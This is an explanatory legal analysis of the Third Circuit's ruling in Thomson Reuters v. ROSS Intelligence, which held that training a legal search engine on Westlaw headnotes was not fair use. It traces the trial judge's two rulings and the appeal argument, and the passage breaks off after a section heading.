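# Transformative purpose in the Third Circuit's Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence decision

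## What did ROSS copy, and what does fair use ask about it?

On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, did not make fair use of editorial summaries from the Westlaw database when it trained a competing search engine on them. It was the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training.

Fair use is a defence in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Authors, news outlets and music labels have filed dozens of lawsuits against technology companies over AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), and the companies usually answer that training is fair use. The ROSS case predates most of these lawsuits. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued in 2020, and ROSS closed its platform in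 2021, blaming the cost of the litigation. ROSS's product found existing passages in judicial opinions and showed them to lawyers, unlike generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote for a panel that also included Judges L. Felipe Restrepo and Emil Bove that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

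### Free opinions, protected headnotes

American courts make much of the law by deciding cases, so lawyers have to find the earlier opinions that bear on a question. Few official reporters published those opinions in the early republic, so private companies did, including West Publishing, now part of Thomson Reuters. Readers still needed a way to find the right case. ROSS Intelligence's *Brief for Appellant* (2025) credits two New York lawyers, Benjamin and Austin Abbott, with an index that grouped cases by legal topic and principle. West bought the United States Digest in 1889 and based its own index on that digest's scheme.

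That index is the Key Number System, which the online service Westlaw still uses. Each legal topic has a number, and clicking the number brings up a list of cases that make the same point. Headnotes link the numbers to the opinions. A headnote is a Westlaw editor's short summary of one point of law in a judicial opinion, and a five-page opinion may have ten. Headnotes appear above the opinion's text, and clicking one takes the reader to the passage it summarises.

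Nobody owns the copyright in judicial opinions. The Supreme Court said so in its first copyright case, *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), and again in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888), reasoning that what judges write is an authentic statement of the law, which every citizen must be free to publish. A month after *Banks*, the Court held in *Callaghan v. Myers* that a reporter, the person who compiles a court's opinions for publication, can have copyright in his own explanatory material, but not in the opinions. Thomson Reuters likewise disclaims any right in the opinions and claims copyright in the headnotes, the Key Number System and the synopses that its editors add.

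It is hard to say whether headnotes are original, because their editors work so closely from the judges' words. In its guidelines, Westlaw tells editors to generally follow the court's language, but also to keep each headnote under 800 characters where possible, include only the essential facts, and make it intelligible to someone who does not have the opinion at hand. ROSS argued that an editor who tracks a judge's wording adds no original expression, which is all that copyright protects. But originality requires only a minimal degree of creativity under *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), in which the Supreme Court refused protection to an alphabetical telephone directory.

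The oral argument in June 2026 showed how low the bar for originality is. ROSS's reply brief had compared one headnote, from an opinion called *Seymour*, with its source to show how little the editor had changed. But Judge Bove observed that the editor had picked three sentences out of a paragraph, stripped the citations and condensed the rest, all of which took judgment about what mattered (transcript, Third Circuit, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, 2026). The panel held that the disputed headnotes were original because the editors' choices of legal issue, facts and wording showed the minimal "creative spark" that copyright requires. As the commentator Markus Brinsa points out in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the panel left open whether a headnote that repeats a court's words verbatim would qualify, since none of the headnotes before it did so.

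### From headnote to search result

ROSS grew out of a project by three computer science students at the University of Toronto. They had entered a competition in which IBM invited teams to use its Watson computer to solve a problem in some industry, and they chose legal research. Lawyers at the time searched mostly with keywords joined by operators such as AND and OR, and the students wanted a program that would accept questions in plain English.

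ROSS had about ten million opinions, all free to use, but no examples of good answers. Its program would learn from inputs paired with outputs, so it needed many legal questions, each with passages that someone had already judged as answers. ROSS first sought a licence to use Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters does not let customers use Westlaw to develop a competing platform, as Judge Stephanos Bibas (2023) recounted in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. (Bibas is a Third Circuit judge, but he was sitting as the trial judge in the federal district court in Delaware.) ROSS then hired a legal-research contractor, LegalEase Solutions, which brought in a subcontractor, Morae Global.

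The contractors wrote about 25,000 question-and-answer memoranda, called the "bulk memos". Each had one question that a lawyer would ask and four to six answers quoted directly from judicial opinions. The drafters worked by hand and, for a time, with a bot that scraped text. They drew on thousands of Westlaw headnotes because these gave them "an easy way" to frame the questions. ROSS says it learned this only later. In 2023 it still maintained that headnotes had merely influenced questions that lawyers then drafted. By the time of the appeal, it no longer disputed that the contractors had copied headnotes or that their copying legally counted as its own.

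An invented example shows how the process worked. Suppose a judge writes, in the middle of a long paragraph: "The defendant tells us he never read the agreement. That is no answer. A man who puts his name to a bargain, and has not been tricked into it, takes it as he finds it." A Westlaw editor turns this into the headnote "Absent fraud, a party who signs a contract is bound by its terms even if the party did not read them." A memo drafter then writes the question "Absent fraud, is a party who signs a contract bound by its terms even if the party did not read them?" The legal point is the judge's and anyone may use it, but the phrasing is the editor's. Thomson Reuters described the memo questions as essentially headnotes with question marks at the end, which would be a fair description of this one.

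Next the drafter collects passages from opinions and grades them. Every memo needed at least one passage of each grade.

| Grade | Meaning | Illustrative passage |
|---|---|---|
| Great | Answers the question completely | The judge's own remarks on the unread agreement |
| Good | Answers most of it | Another court holds a tenant to a lease that she only skimmed |
| Topical | Answers it somewhat | A court explains why a signature is evidence of consent |
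| Irrelevant | Does not answer it | A court discusses the deadline for an appeal |

The passage graded "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. So the editors' work supplied the wording of the question and often identified the best answer too.

The bad answers were included on purpose, and Mark Davies, who argued the appeal for ROSS, told the panel that training requires them. A program trained only on good passages could learn to rate every passage highly, and its data would contain nothing to correct that error.

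ROSS then encoded the words of the memos as numbers so that a computer could use them, and ran them through a component called the Featurizer, which performed mathematical calculations on the text. The brief by ROSS Intelligence explains the learning in terms of a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by the weights on those connections, adds them up and passes the result to the next layer. During training, the weights change according to whether the network's output was right. In the illustrative case, if the network rated the passage about the appeal deadline above the judge's remarks on the unread agreement, training would shift the weights to reverse that order. Over thousands of memos, the network picks up patterns in what makes a passage responsive to a question, and these patterns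 also apply to questions that no memo contained. Davies told the panel that the finished engine could answer any sort of legal question because it had learned how legal language fits together.

A lawyer using the finished product might type, "My client signed a lease without reading it. Can she get out of it?" The engine would search the ten million opinions and return a ranked list of quotations from them. It would not show any headnotes or write any text of its own. Davies presented this as a safeguard against invented answers. When Judge Bove pressed him on how using ROSS differed from logging in to Westlaw, he conceded that for a user trying to find a case, "at some level, they're the same".

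The copying that Thomson Reuters complained of all happened while ROSS was building its product. Thomson Reuters said that ROSS kept copies of the bulk memos on its servers, loaded them into its machine-learning portal, sent another copy to a second server and made more on employees' computers. As Bibas noted, hosting a copy on a server counts as copying in US law, whether or not a customer ever sees it. Lawyers call this intermediate copying, meaning copying done to make a product whose final form does not show the copied material. Courts had excused some of it before, notably in software disputes.

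### How many headnotes the ruling covers

Thomson Reuters contends that all of the roughly 25,000 memo questions are copies, but it asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when no material fact is genuinely in dispute, on only 2,830 of them. That number came from the work of ROSS's own expert, who paired every memo question with the most similar headnote and every headnote with the most similar passage of an opinion, then scored each pair's similarity from one to five. In 2,830 instances, the question closely matched a headnote that was not a verbatim or near-verbatim copy of the opinion. That is roughly the pattern one would expect if the drafters had worked from the headnotes.

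In 2023 Bibas thought the matter too unsettled to decide without a jury. Thomson Reuters had not identified 1,623 of the headnotes precisely enough. For another 1,019, ROSS had evidence that the resemblance came from the wording of the judicial opinions. ROSS raised no specific objection to the last 188, but a jury still had to decide whether those headnotes were protectable.

By February 2025 the judge had changed his mind. According to the law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he himself compared every memo question in the batch with the headnote and the opinion. He decided he did not need an expert because, as a lawyer and judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes and so well placed to judge the similarity, in a passage quoted by another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit. For 2,243 headnotes he found the copying so plain that no reasonable juror could deny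 it, and he held that ROSS had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright in them. He left other headnotes and the Key Number System for trial, according to Ballard Spahr (2025), so the appeal concerned those 2,243.

Davies, arguing for ROSS, told the panel that the company had copied just 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,400 headnotes, which is close to the total number of bulk memos and ten times the 2,243 in the judgment. The 2,243 are about 0.008 per cent of the collection.

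### The four factors

Copying protected expression is lawful if the use is fair. Judges developed the doctrine case by case, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976, with four factors for courts to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, where creative works get more protection than factual ones;
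3. the amount and importance of the part used, in relation to the work as a whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the four fair use factors together, and the side that wins more factors doesn't necessarily win the case. At oral argument, Judge Restrepo asked who should win if the second and third factors favored ROSS and the first and fourth favored Thomson Reuters. Davies answered that ROSS should. According to the law firm Klehr Harrison, the district court had split the factors that way and ruled for Thomson Reuters because it considered the fourth factor the most important and the first the next most important.

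The panel was harder on ROSS than the district court had been. According to Brinsa's account of the opinion, the second factor slightly favored ROSS because headnotes are published and largely factual, but the third weighed against it. The tiny percentage ROSS copied did not help it, because each headnote is a complete work and the panel asked whether ROSS had taken more than it needed. The panel found that it had, since ROSS had no transformative purpose and could have written its questions from ten million free opinions.

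That reasoning on the third factor depends on the first, because you can't tell how much a copier needed without knowing what the copying was for. Davies similarly linked the first factor to the fourth, in ROSS's favour, arguing that such a transformative use narrowed the question of market harm. The court's description of ROSS's purpose therefore mattered a great deal to both sides.

### Purpose after Campbell and Warhol

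The word "transformative" in fair use law comes from *Toward a Fair Use Standard*, a 1990 article by Pierre Leval, then a federal trial judge in New York. It does not appear in section 107, but the Supreme Court adopted it four years later in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*. In that case, the rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a crude parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher refused permission. A court of appeals ruled against the group, largely because it had sold the record for profit and the court presumed commercial uses are unfair.

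The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that presumption. It said that a court applying the first factor should ask whether, and to what extent, the new work adds something new, with a further purpose or different character, rather than merely taking the place of the original. Transformation is therefore a matter of degree, and the Court said that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature counts against it.

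Under *Campbell*, courts also consider why the copier needed this particular work. A parodist has a good reason to borrow from a song, because the audience must recognise it to get the joke. The justification is weaker for someone who borrows a well-known tune without commenting on it. If he took it only to get attention, or to "avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh", his claim to fairness shrinks and may vanish. The Court sent the case back for more evidence, including on the market for non-parody rap versions of the original song, without ruling that the parody was fair.

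Over the next three decades, some lower courts treated any new meaning or message as nearly decisive. That approach was hard to reconcile with the Copyright Act's grant to owners of the exclusive right to make derivative works, such as translations and film versions. A film of a novel adds a lot of new expression, but the studio still needs a licence. The Supreme Court addressed this tension in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts v. Goldsmith* (2023).

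Lynn Goldsmith, a photographer, took a portrait of the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use it once as a reference for an illustration, which it commissioned from Andy Warhol. Warhol made the illustration, then used the photograph for fifteen more works that the licence did not cover. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company, Condé Nast, paid the Andy Warhol Foundation $10,000 to use one of the fifteen, an orange silkscreen, on the cover of a commemorative issue. Goldsmith received no money and no credit. She also licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines, and that year *People* paid her $1,000 to use one in its own commemorative issue.

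The Foundation argued that the silkscreen had a new meaning because Warhol had turned a vulnerable young man into an icon and commented on celebrity. Seven of the nine justices thought this insufficient. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for them, considered only the use in dispute, the 2016 licence to Condé Nast, and gave no view on whether Warhol had made the series lawfully or whether a museum could display it. She found that the silkscreen and the photograph had substantially the same purpose in that use, since both were portraits of Prince for magazine stories about him. The licence was also commercial, and the Foundation had no convincing reason for needing Goldsmith's photograph in particular.

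Her opinion uses Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans for contrast. The label on a can is there to sell soup, while Warhol copied it to comment on consumer culture, and the comment depends on the label. Licensing the same painting to a soup company as a logo might be judged differently, because the painting would then serve the same purpose as the label. Fairness depends on the particular use made of a work, so the answer can vary for the same picture.

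Under the general test from the case, new expression or meaning is relevant, but a court must ask how far the purpose of the use differs from that of the original and weigh that difference against any commercial character of the use. If the two purposes are the same or very close and the use is commercial, the first factor will probably weigh against the copier unless there is some other justification for the copying. The standard example is a need to comment on the original. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Chief Justice John Roberts, objected that the majority had given almost no weight to Warhol's changes to the photograph and had left artists too little room to build on earlier work.

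Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes a purpose. In *Warhol*, the purpose could be described as commenting on celebrity or as illustrating a magazine story about Prince, and the second description decided the case. ROSS's use can also be described in two ways. Its lawyers said that Westlaw's headnotes serve as an index, whereas ROSS used them to teach a machine the language of the law. The panel said more broadly that Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and that ROSS used them to build something that does the same.

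*Warhol* does not settle the choice by itself. Condé Nast's readers could see Goldsmith's composition under Warhol's colours, whereas ROSS's customers never saw a headnote, and Davies pressed that difference at the argument. The panel gave the difference some weight. In a passage quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work...* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", but called the use "minimally transformative at best". That counts for something on a sliding scale, but a commercial copier whose use is so slightly transformative needs a good reason for taking this material rather than some other. When Montgomery-Reeves asked at the argument whether ROSS could have written its questions from the opinions themselves, Davies agreed that it could.

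## Why did the trial judge change his mind about ROSS's purpose?

Bibas ruled on ROSS's fair-use defence twice. In September 2023 he left the question of ROSS's purpose to a jury, and in February 2025 he decided it himself, in favour of Thomson Reuters. His reading of two old software cases changed between the rulings, while the evidence about ROSS's purpose stayed much the same.

### The 2023 ruling

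ROSS used the headnotes commercially, partly to compete with Westlaw. Thomson Reuters argued that this weighed heavily against fair use under *Warhol*, which the Supreme Court had decided four months earlier. But Bibas declined to "overread one decision". He noted that the copier in *Warhol* had both a profit motive and a use that wasn't transformative, and that the Court had said a use's transformative nature may outweigh its commercial character. He preferred *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a software case in which the Court had given more weight to transformation than to profit.

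The judge took his definition of a transformative use from *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 appeals court decision on Google Books. Under that definition, a transformative use communicates something new and different from the original "or expands its utility". A search tool can expand a work's utility without commenting on the work.

Thomson Reuters argued that Westlaw synthesises the law on a research platform and that ROSS used those syntheses to build another one. ROSS answered that headnotes annotate opinions for people who click through them, whereas its engine took a question and returned a quotation. It also relied on *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, excused companies that had copied video-game software to learn how it worked. *Sony* was especially useful to ROSS because the court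 called the copier's product "wholly new" even though it did much the same job as Sony's console. If that reasoning extended to headnotes, a product could compete with Westlaw and still be transformative.

Bibas thought that whether the copying was transformative depended on what the program had learned. ROSS said it had studied the headnotes and quotations only to find patterns in language. Thomson Reuters said ROSS had copied its editors' creative decisions because it wanted to replicate them, and that turning the text into numbers was merely translation, which copyright owners have the right to control. Bibas wrote that if ROSS was right, this was transformative intermediate copying. If ROSS had instead used the untransformed text to make its AI reproduce the editors' drafting, the software cases would not help it. A reasonable jury could have believed either side, so he denied both summary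 judgment.

It is hard to see how a jury would have answered the question. From the invented memo about the unread contract, the program learns which words in a passage tend to answer a question about signing without reading, which is a pattern in language. But a Westlaw editor had already picked out the legal point in such examples, and often the best passage too, so the program could learn some of the editors' judgment along with the pattern. The program wrote no text, though, so it could not reproduce anyone's drafting in the ordinary sense.

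The ruling looked encouraging for AI developers. In its commentary *Reuters v. ROSS*, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted Bibas's unqualified statement that the copying was transformative if the AI had only studied language patterns. The firm thought his wording would support fair use even if the engine sometimes accidentally produced a headnote verbatim.

### The 2025 ruling

Bibas postponed the trial on his own initiative four days before it was due to start on 26 August 2024, according to ROSS Intelligence's *Petition for Certification Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)* (2025), and then invited both sides to file new motions. He later explained that he had studied the case materials more closely as the trial approached and realised that his first ruling "had not gone far enough". He heard argument in December and ruled on 11 February 2025, opening his opinion with the remark that "a wise man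 knows when he is wrong". The ruling was the first in which a US court reached a conclusion on fair use in AI training, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

The judge began his analysis of the first fair use factor by considering whether ROSS's use was commercial. ROSS admitted that it was, and it stood to profit from the headnotes without paying the customary price, but commercial use alone did not decide the factor.

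Next, Bibas compared ROSS's purpose with Thomson Reuters's, as *Warhol* requires. Thomson Reuters uses headnotes and key numbers mainly to help researchers navigate Westlaw. (The parties disputed whether it also uses them to improve Westlaw's own search tool.) ROSS used the headnotes as data to build a legal research tool, and Bibas thought that tool returned existing opinions in a similar way to Westlaw, which returns a list of cases with fitting headnotes. Both sides agreed that they were competitors, so he wrote that this factor looked simple "at first glance."

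ROSS's customers never saw the headnotes, which made the question harder. Bibas accepted that courts had allowed intermediate copying under the first factor, but he gave two reasons why those decisions did not help ROSS.

Bibas distinguished the intermediate-copying cases partly because they all concerned computer code. The Supreme Court had said in *Google v. Oracle* that programs, unlike books and films, almost always serve functional purposes, so he thought the fair-use considerations for code did not always apply to written words.

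The other was necessity. The companies in *Sega* and *Sony* had to copy code to get at unprotected information, such as what a game must do to run on a console. But headnotes and the opinions they summarize are in plain English, so anyone can read the legal point and put it in new words. Bibas returned to this under the fourth factor, saying that ROSS could have created everything it needed itself, or paid LegalEase to create it, without infringing.

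After setting aside the software cases, the judge looked to the "broad purpose and character" of the use. He concluded that it was not transformative because ROSS had taken the headnotes to make it easier to develop a competing research tool. The panel later put this less strongly, allowing for a slight difference in use.

Because the technology was changing rapidly, Bibas then told readers that "only non-generative AI is before me today". There was some need to clarify this, since the full title of Morrison Foerster's commentary on his first ruling had described ROSS's system as generative. But he did not explain why a system that writes new text should be treated differently. Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a critique written within hours of the decision, called the distinction murky for that reason.

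### What changed between the rulings

Bibas wrote that he had sent the first factor to a jury because of *Sega* and *Sony*, but had since realised that both cases were about code and depended in part on the need to copy. In 2023 he had assumed that copying prose to learn its patterns was legally comparable to copying code to learn its functions. In 2025 he rejected that assumption. ROSS would therefore have lost the first factor even if its program had learned only language patterns, so a jury had nothing left to decide on that factor.

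*Warhol* does not explain the reversal. Bibas called it the "newer framework" in 2025, but he had already considered it in 2023 and chosen not to rely on it.

New evidence does not explain the change either. Bibas said he was withdrawing his earlier fair-use ruling "with new information and understanding", but he pointed to no new information about ROSS's purpose and described the relevant facts as undisputed. The record had become clearer on other points, including how much ROSS had copied. At the December hearing, ROSS's lawyer confirmed that the company had used 80 per cent of the bulk memos for training and the other 20 per cent to validate the results.

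Another clarification favoured ROSS. In 2023 Bibas thought the parties still disputed how the AI worked and what it showed users. Discussing the third factor, he wrote that if the AI worked as ROSS said, the use was "likely fair use". ROSS lost in 2025 even though Bibas by then accepted an important part of its account, finding it undisputed that users saw no headnotes.

### How he scored the four factors

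| Factor | September 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First: purpose and character | For the jury | Thomson Reuters |
| Second: nature of the work | For the jury, leaning towards ROSS | ROSS |
| Third: amount used | For the jury, leaning towards ROSS | ROSS |
| Fourth: effect on the market | For the jury | Thomson Reuters |

ROSS won the second fair use factor because writing a headnote takes less creativity than writing a novel. It won the third because no headnotes reached the public, and Bibas held that the relevant amount is the amount made available to people who might use it as a substitute. He did not count it in ROSS's favor that the company had copied only a small percentage of Westlaw's headnotes, because a few thousand headnotes could be the heart of Westlaw, just as the Supreme Court had held that 300 words could be the heart of President Ford's memoirs.

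On the fourth factor, Bibas found that ROSS had meant to build a market substitute for Westlaw. ROSS also had the burden of proving that its copying would not harm the potential market for AI training data, and had not done so. He gave this factor the most weight and the second factor the least.

The advocacy group Authors Alliance saw an inconsistency in the ruling. Its *The First AI Fair Use Ruling Fails to Persuade* (2025) pointed out that Bibas counted only what the public could see under the third factor but held private copies against ROSS under the first. The two positions can be reconciled, since the third factor is about how much someone took and the first is about why, and a copy that nobody sees can still help to build a rival product. But this means hiding the headnotes won ROSS a factor that carried little weight in the result.

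### The search cases he left out

Sag's main complaint was about precedent. Courts had found fair use when companies and libraries copied whole works to detect plagiarism (*A.V. v. iParadigms*), to make library books searchable (*Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*) and to build a book search engine (*Authors Guild v. Google*). Sag saw no obvious way to distinguish these uses from training a program to link legal questions to relevant case law. The 2025 opinion did not compare ROSS's purpose with the purposes in any of those cases.

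Bibas knew of at least two of these cases. In 2023 he took his definition of transformative use from *Authors Guild v. Google*, and he cited that case and *iParadigms* for the point that courts consistently uphold verbatim intermediate copying when the public never sees the copy. In 2025 he cited *Authors Guild v. Google* four times, on the relative weight of the fair use factors and on the second and third factors, but not when discussing the purpose of ROSS's use. He did not mention *iParadigms*.

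The cases Sag lists badly weaken the judge's first reason for setting the intermediate-copying cases aside. The decisions the judge discussed were all about code, but the copiers in Sag's cases had copied student papers and books. Authors Alliance added *Sundeman v. Seajay Society* (1998), in which an appeals court found it fair to copy an entire unpublished manuscript so that a scholar could study it and write about it. That case also involved text rather than software, though a scholar's copy is very different from a commercial rival's.

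His second reason, that ROSS did not need to copy Westlaw, holds up better. Nobody can make a book searchable without copying it, whereas ROSS could have trained its engine on questions written directly from the opinions. Sag was not persuaded by the necessity argument even in the software cases, because whether copying is necessary depends on how broadly one defines the need. Google needed Oracle's code to make its phones suit programmers who already knew Java, but other smartphones worked without catering to them. Likewise, ROSS needed good legal questions to train its engine, though not necessarily Westlaw's. Bibas was right if the issue is whether ROSS needed Westlaw's questions in particular, but he never tested the distinction against the search cases, where it might have helped his argument most.

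### A hard question for the appeal court

A party must normally wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Under a federal exception, section 1292(b), a trial judge can certify a question for immediate appeal if it is a controlling question of law, there are substantial grounds for disagreement about the answer, and an early ruling would bring the case closer to its end. ROSS asked for this a little over a month after it lost. Bibas agreed in early April 2025, before ROSS had filed a reply to Thomson Reuters's objections. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Allows Early Appeal of Westlaw AI Fair-Use Decision* (2025) reported that he postponed a jury trial on the remaining claims. The trial had been due to start the following month.

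In its petition to appeal, ROSS Intelligence compared the judge's two rulings to show how far a judge could disagree with himself about whether the use was transformative. It argued that both were wrong because neither had properly asked whether ROSS had made something new. It also argued that a tool answering a plain question with a quotation differs in character from one that leaves users to sort through scores of headnotes.

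In a short opinion on 23 May, Bibas explained why he had certified the fair use question for an early appeal. It was a controlling question because ROSS would have a complete defence if he had got it wrong, and the dispute was mainly legal. There were grounds for disagreement because the Third Circuit had not yet addressed the issue and his second ruling had "considered the same precedents as the first but came out differently". He called the questions "hard and close". An appeal now might also avoid an expensive trial. He noted that Pierre Leval, whose article had introduced the word "transformative", had certified a fair use question in the same way as a trial judge in 1992.

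The judge remained confident that his second ruling was correct, but gave ROSS "a reasonable chance" of winning the appeal. When he restated his view of the first factor, he left out the software cases. He now wrote that headnotes are a tool that identifies the important parts of a large body of law, and that ROSS had used them to create a competing tool that does the same. This description makes the two purposes identical, but it leaves out the training step that ROSS's defence depended on.

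The Third Circuit agreed to hear the appeal on both fair use and the originality of the Westlaw material, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2025* (2025).

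## How did the Third Circuit weigh ROSS's commercial purpose?

The Third Circuit's reasoning was still under seal when Claims Journal reported the ruling. The court released the opinion the next day, according to Brinsa. Confidential business records may explain the delay. Dale Cendali, who represented Thomson Reuters, had told the judges in June that she could not discuss some of the documents in open court.

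The panel could have avoided fair use by finding the headnotes unoriginal, in which case ROSS would have won without any ruling on AI training. But the judges spent much of the June argument on whether ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, took this as a possible sign that the panel would address the AI question directly, and it did.

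Under *Warhol*, the first factor weighs any difference in purpose against the commercial character of the use. Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the panel, at the start of her opinion, that ROSS aspired to be "a direct competitor" by using the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". The Supreme Court uses "highly similar" to describe a purpose so close to the original's that a commercial copier will usually need some other justification.

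### A commercial use, on ROSS's own admission

ROSS's commercial purpose was easy to establish because ROSS had agreed, in a joint statement of undisputed facts, that its research platform was commercial and for profit and that the two companies were competitors. Cendali reminded the Third Circuit of this at the argument. Montgomery-Reeves calls the product a "for-profit AI platform" when she sets out the facts.

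ROSS had admitted that the copying itself was commercial, according to Jenner & Block's summary of the 2025 ruling. That left it little room on appeal to separate the training from the platform by arguing that it trained internally and never sold the headnotes. The argument probably would not have helped much anyway, because a company can profit from copied material without reselling it.

ROSS's profit motive did not settle the first factor, but an exchange late in the argument made that motive harder to play down. Bove pointed out that ROSS's employees could read the judicial opinions, so they did not need headnotes to access the law. Davies replied that a copier needs only a legitimate reason, and that ROSS was "under huge time pressure" because start-ups have to raise money and move fast. "That sounds very commercial," Bove said, "and you're talking about public policy." Davies agreed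 that start-ups have a commercial element, but credited their energy for America's position in AI.

ROSS's lawyer, Davies, gave a commercial reason for the copying, which was that it saved time. Saving time is valuable to a start-up, but a company that republished the headnotes outright could give the same excuse. Davies had a better argument, that copyright exists to promote progress and that ROSS had been working ten years earlier on the kind of neural network that now drives AI. But that argument is about the value of the technology, and it doesn't explain why ROSS needed the work of Westlaw's editors to build it.

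### The evidence of competition

A use can be commercial without competing with the original. A documentary that includes a few seconds of an old song without paying for it may make money, but nobody watches the documentary instead of buying the song. ROSS's platform was commercial and also competed with Westlaw, and Montgomery-Reeves briefly set out the evidence. ROSS ran advertisements comparing its platform directly with Westlaw, and its prices were "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped the platform would be a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. Cendali's favourite exhibit was an advertisement that invited lawyers to choose ROSS or Westlaw.

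ROSS did not deny any of this at the argument. When Restrepo called it a direct competitor of Westlaw, Davies answered "that's great" and said the country wants competition. When Montgomery-Reeves asked whether ROSS had aimed to be a commercial substitute, Davies said it had been competing and had wanted to bring the country a better legal search technology. He argued that copyright protects works from copying but does not protect companies from rivals.

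In rebuttal, ROSS's counsel questioned what the evidence proved. He told the panel that the advertisements did not even mention headnotes and that the record showed customers leaving ROSS to go back to Westlaw. The returning customers do little to help ROSS's argument about purpose, because people who move between two products are treating them as alternatives. The point about the advertisements is stronger, because an invitation to choose between two search engines bears on the training only if a court treats the purpose of the training as the purpose of the engine. Bove seemed to recognize this distinction. During a discussion of market harm, he told Cendali that the competition seemed "a little disconnected from the use that we're talking about".

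ROSS was open about competing but hid some of its attempts to access Westlaw. According to Brinsa, the panel recounted in a footnote that ROSS had tried to use the login of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this would break Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a solo practitioner. Another used a student account and concealed that he worked for a competitor.

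Davies argued that the panel should not count bad faith against a copier when assessing the character of a use, as courts have sometimes done. He cited *Campbell*, in which the Supreme Court held that asking for permission and being refused does not count against a copier, and he quoted Leval's remark that copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". He also read *Google v. Oracle* as strongly suggesting that bad faith is irrelevant, though he accepted that the Court had not needed to decide the point. The panel did not decide whether good faith still matters, but held that, to whatever extent it does, it cut against ROSS. By addressing the subject only in a footnote, the panel suggested that the case did not depend on it.

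### What the headnotes were for

Purpose was the harder part of the first fair use factor. According to Brinsa, the panel held that Westlaw and ROSS used the headnotes for the same ultimate purpose, to help researchers find relevant law.

The word "ultimate" matters because ROSS's immediate purpose, as the panel acknowledged, was to train a program. But the panel held, in a passage that TechSpot quotes, that ROSS trained the program "for the benefit of its legal-research platform". It treated the training as a means to that end and compared the platform with Westlaw.

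ROSS had tried to keep attention on the training. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists, among the questions presented on appeal, whether fair use protects ROSS's "internal use" of headnotes in memos that served as training data for an engine with "only non-infringing outputs". In its petition for permission to appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) likewise described itself as applying "advanced mathematical and statistical algorithms" to a small fraction of Westlaw's headnotes. Bibas had certified the more neutral question of whether ROSS's alleged use of the headnotes was fair, without describing the use.

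At oral argument, the judges kept returning to ROSS's product. Bove asked why ROSS's engine was transformative and not "just a different type of legal search engine". Davies first answered that the memos differed from headnotes. When Bove said he was asking about the ultimate product, Davies replied that the first factor concerns the purpose and character of the use. Bove asked whether Davies simply did not want to answer.

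Davies then compared the case to *Warhol*, saying that the pictures there had looked similar too. This was an odd example, since the Warhol Foundation lost. Bove complained that there was "a lot of dancing going on" and asked again how ROSS differed from what happens when he logs into Westlaw in the morning. Davies then conceded that, for a user who wants to find a case, the two were at some level the same.

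He listed differences, including the plain-English questions, the answers quoted from real opinions and the very different way the product operated "internally". Restrepo was unimpressed by that last difference and soon asked how any of this was transformational from the user's perspective.

When Judge Restrepo asked about the user, he presumably meant the lawyer doing the research, but Davies took him to mean whoever was using the headnotes, which was ROSS. So Davies answered by contrasting Westlaw's index with ROSS's training, in which the model learned "how to think like a lawyer".

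The text of section 107 gives Davies some support. It refers to the purpose and character of "the use", and Thomson Reuters sued over the copying done for training. *Warhol* also tells courts to look at the specific use in dispute, and Davies relied on that more than once. But a specific use can still have a further aim. In *Warhol*, the Court looked at one licence to one magazine and then asked what the picture was for in that magazine. A court that looks only at ROSS's training runs can likewise ask what the training was for, and the only purpose ROSS could give was building a legal search engine.

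Bove later described two versions of the case to Cendali. In the one he guessed she would like, headnotes were a "cheat sheet" to opinions everybody could already read, and ROSS had taken a shortcut. In the other, ROSS had used headnotes to train technology materially different from Westlaw's. He asked her what the record showed about the training.

Cendali said that the training was "just a means to an end" and that both companies had the same purpose of running "dueling legal research platforms". ROSS's product "spat back cases", she said, and so does Westlaw. She also quoted *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in California found it transformative to train a generative AI model on books. That judge had agreed with Bibas about ROSS, and described its use as taking a system for finding court opinions to train a competing tool for the same task. The panel's reasoning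 is close to Cendali's answer.

### The same copying, described twice

The invented headnote about the unread contract shows how much depends on the description.

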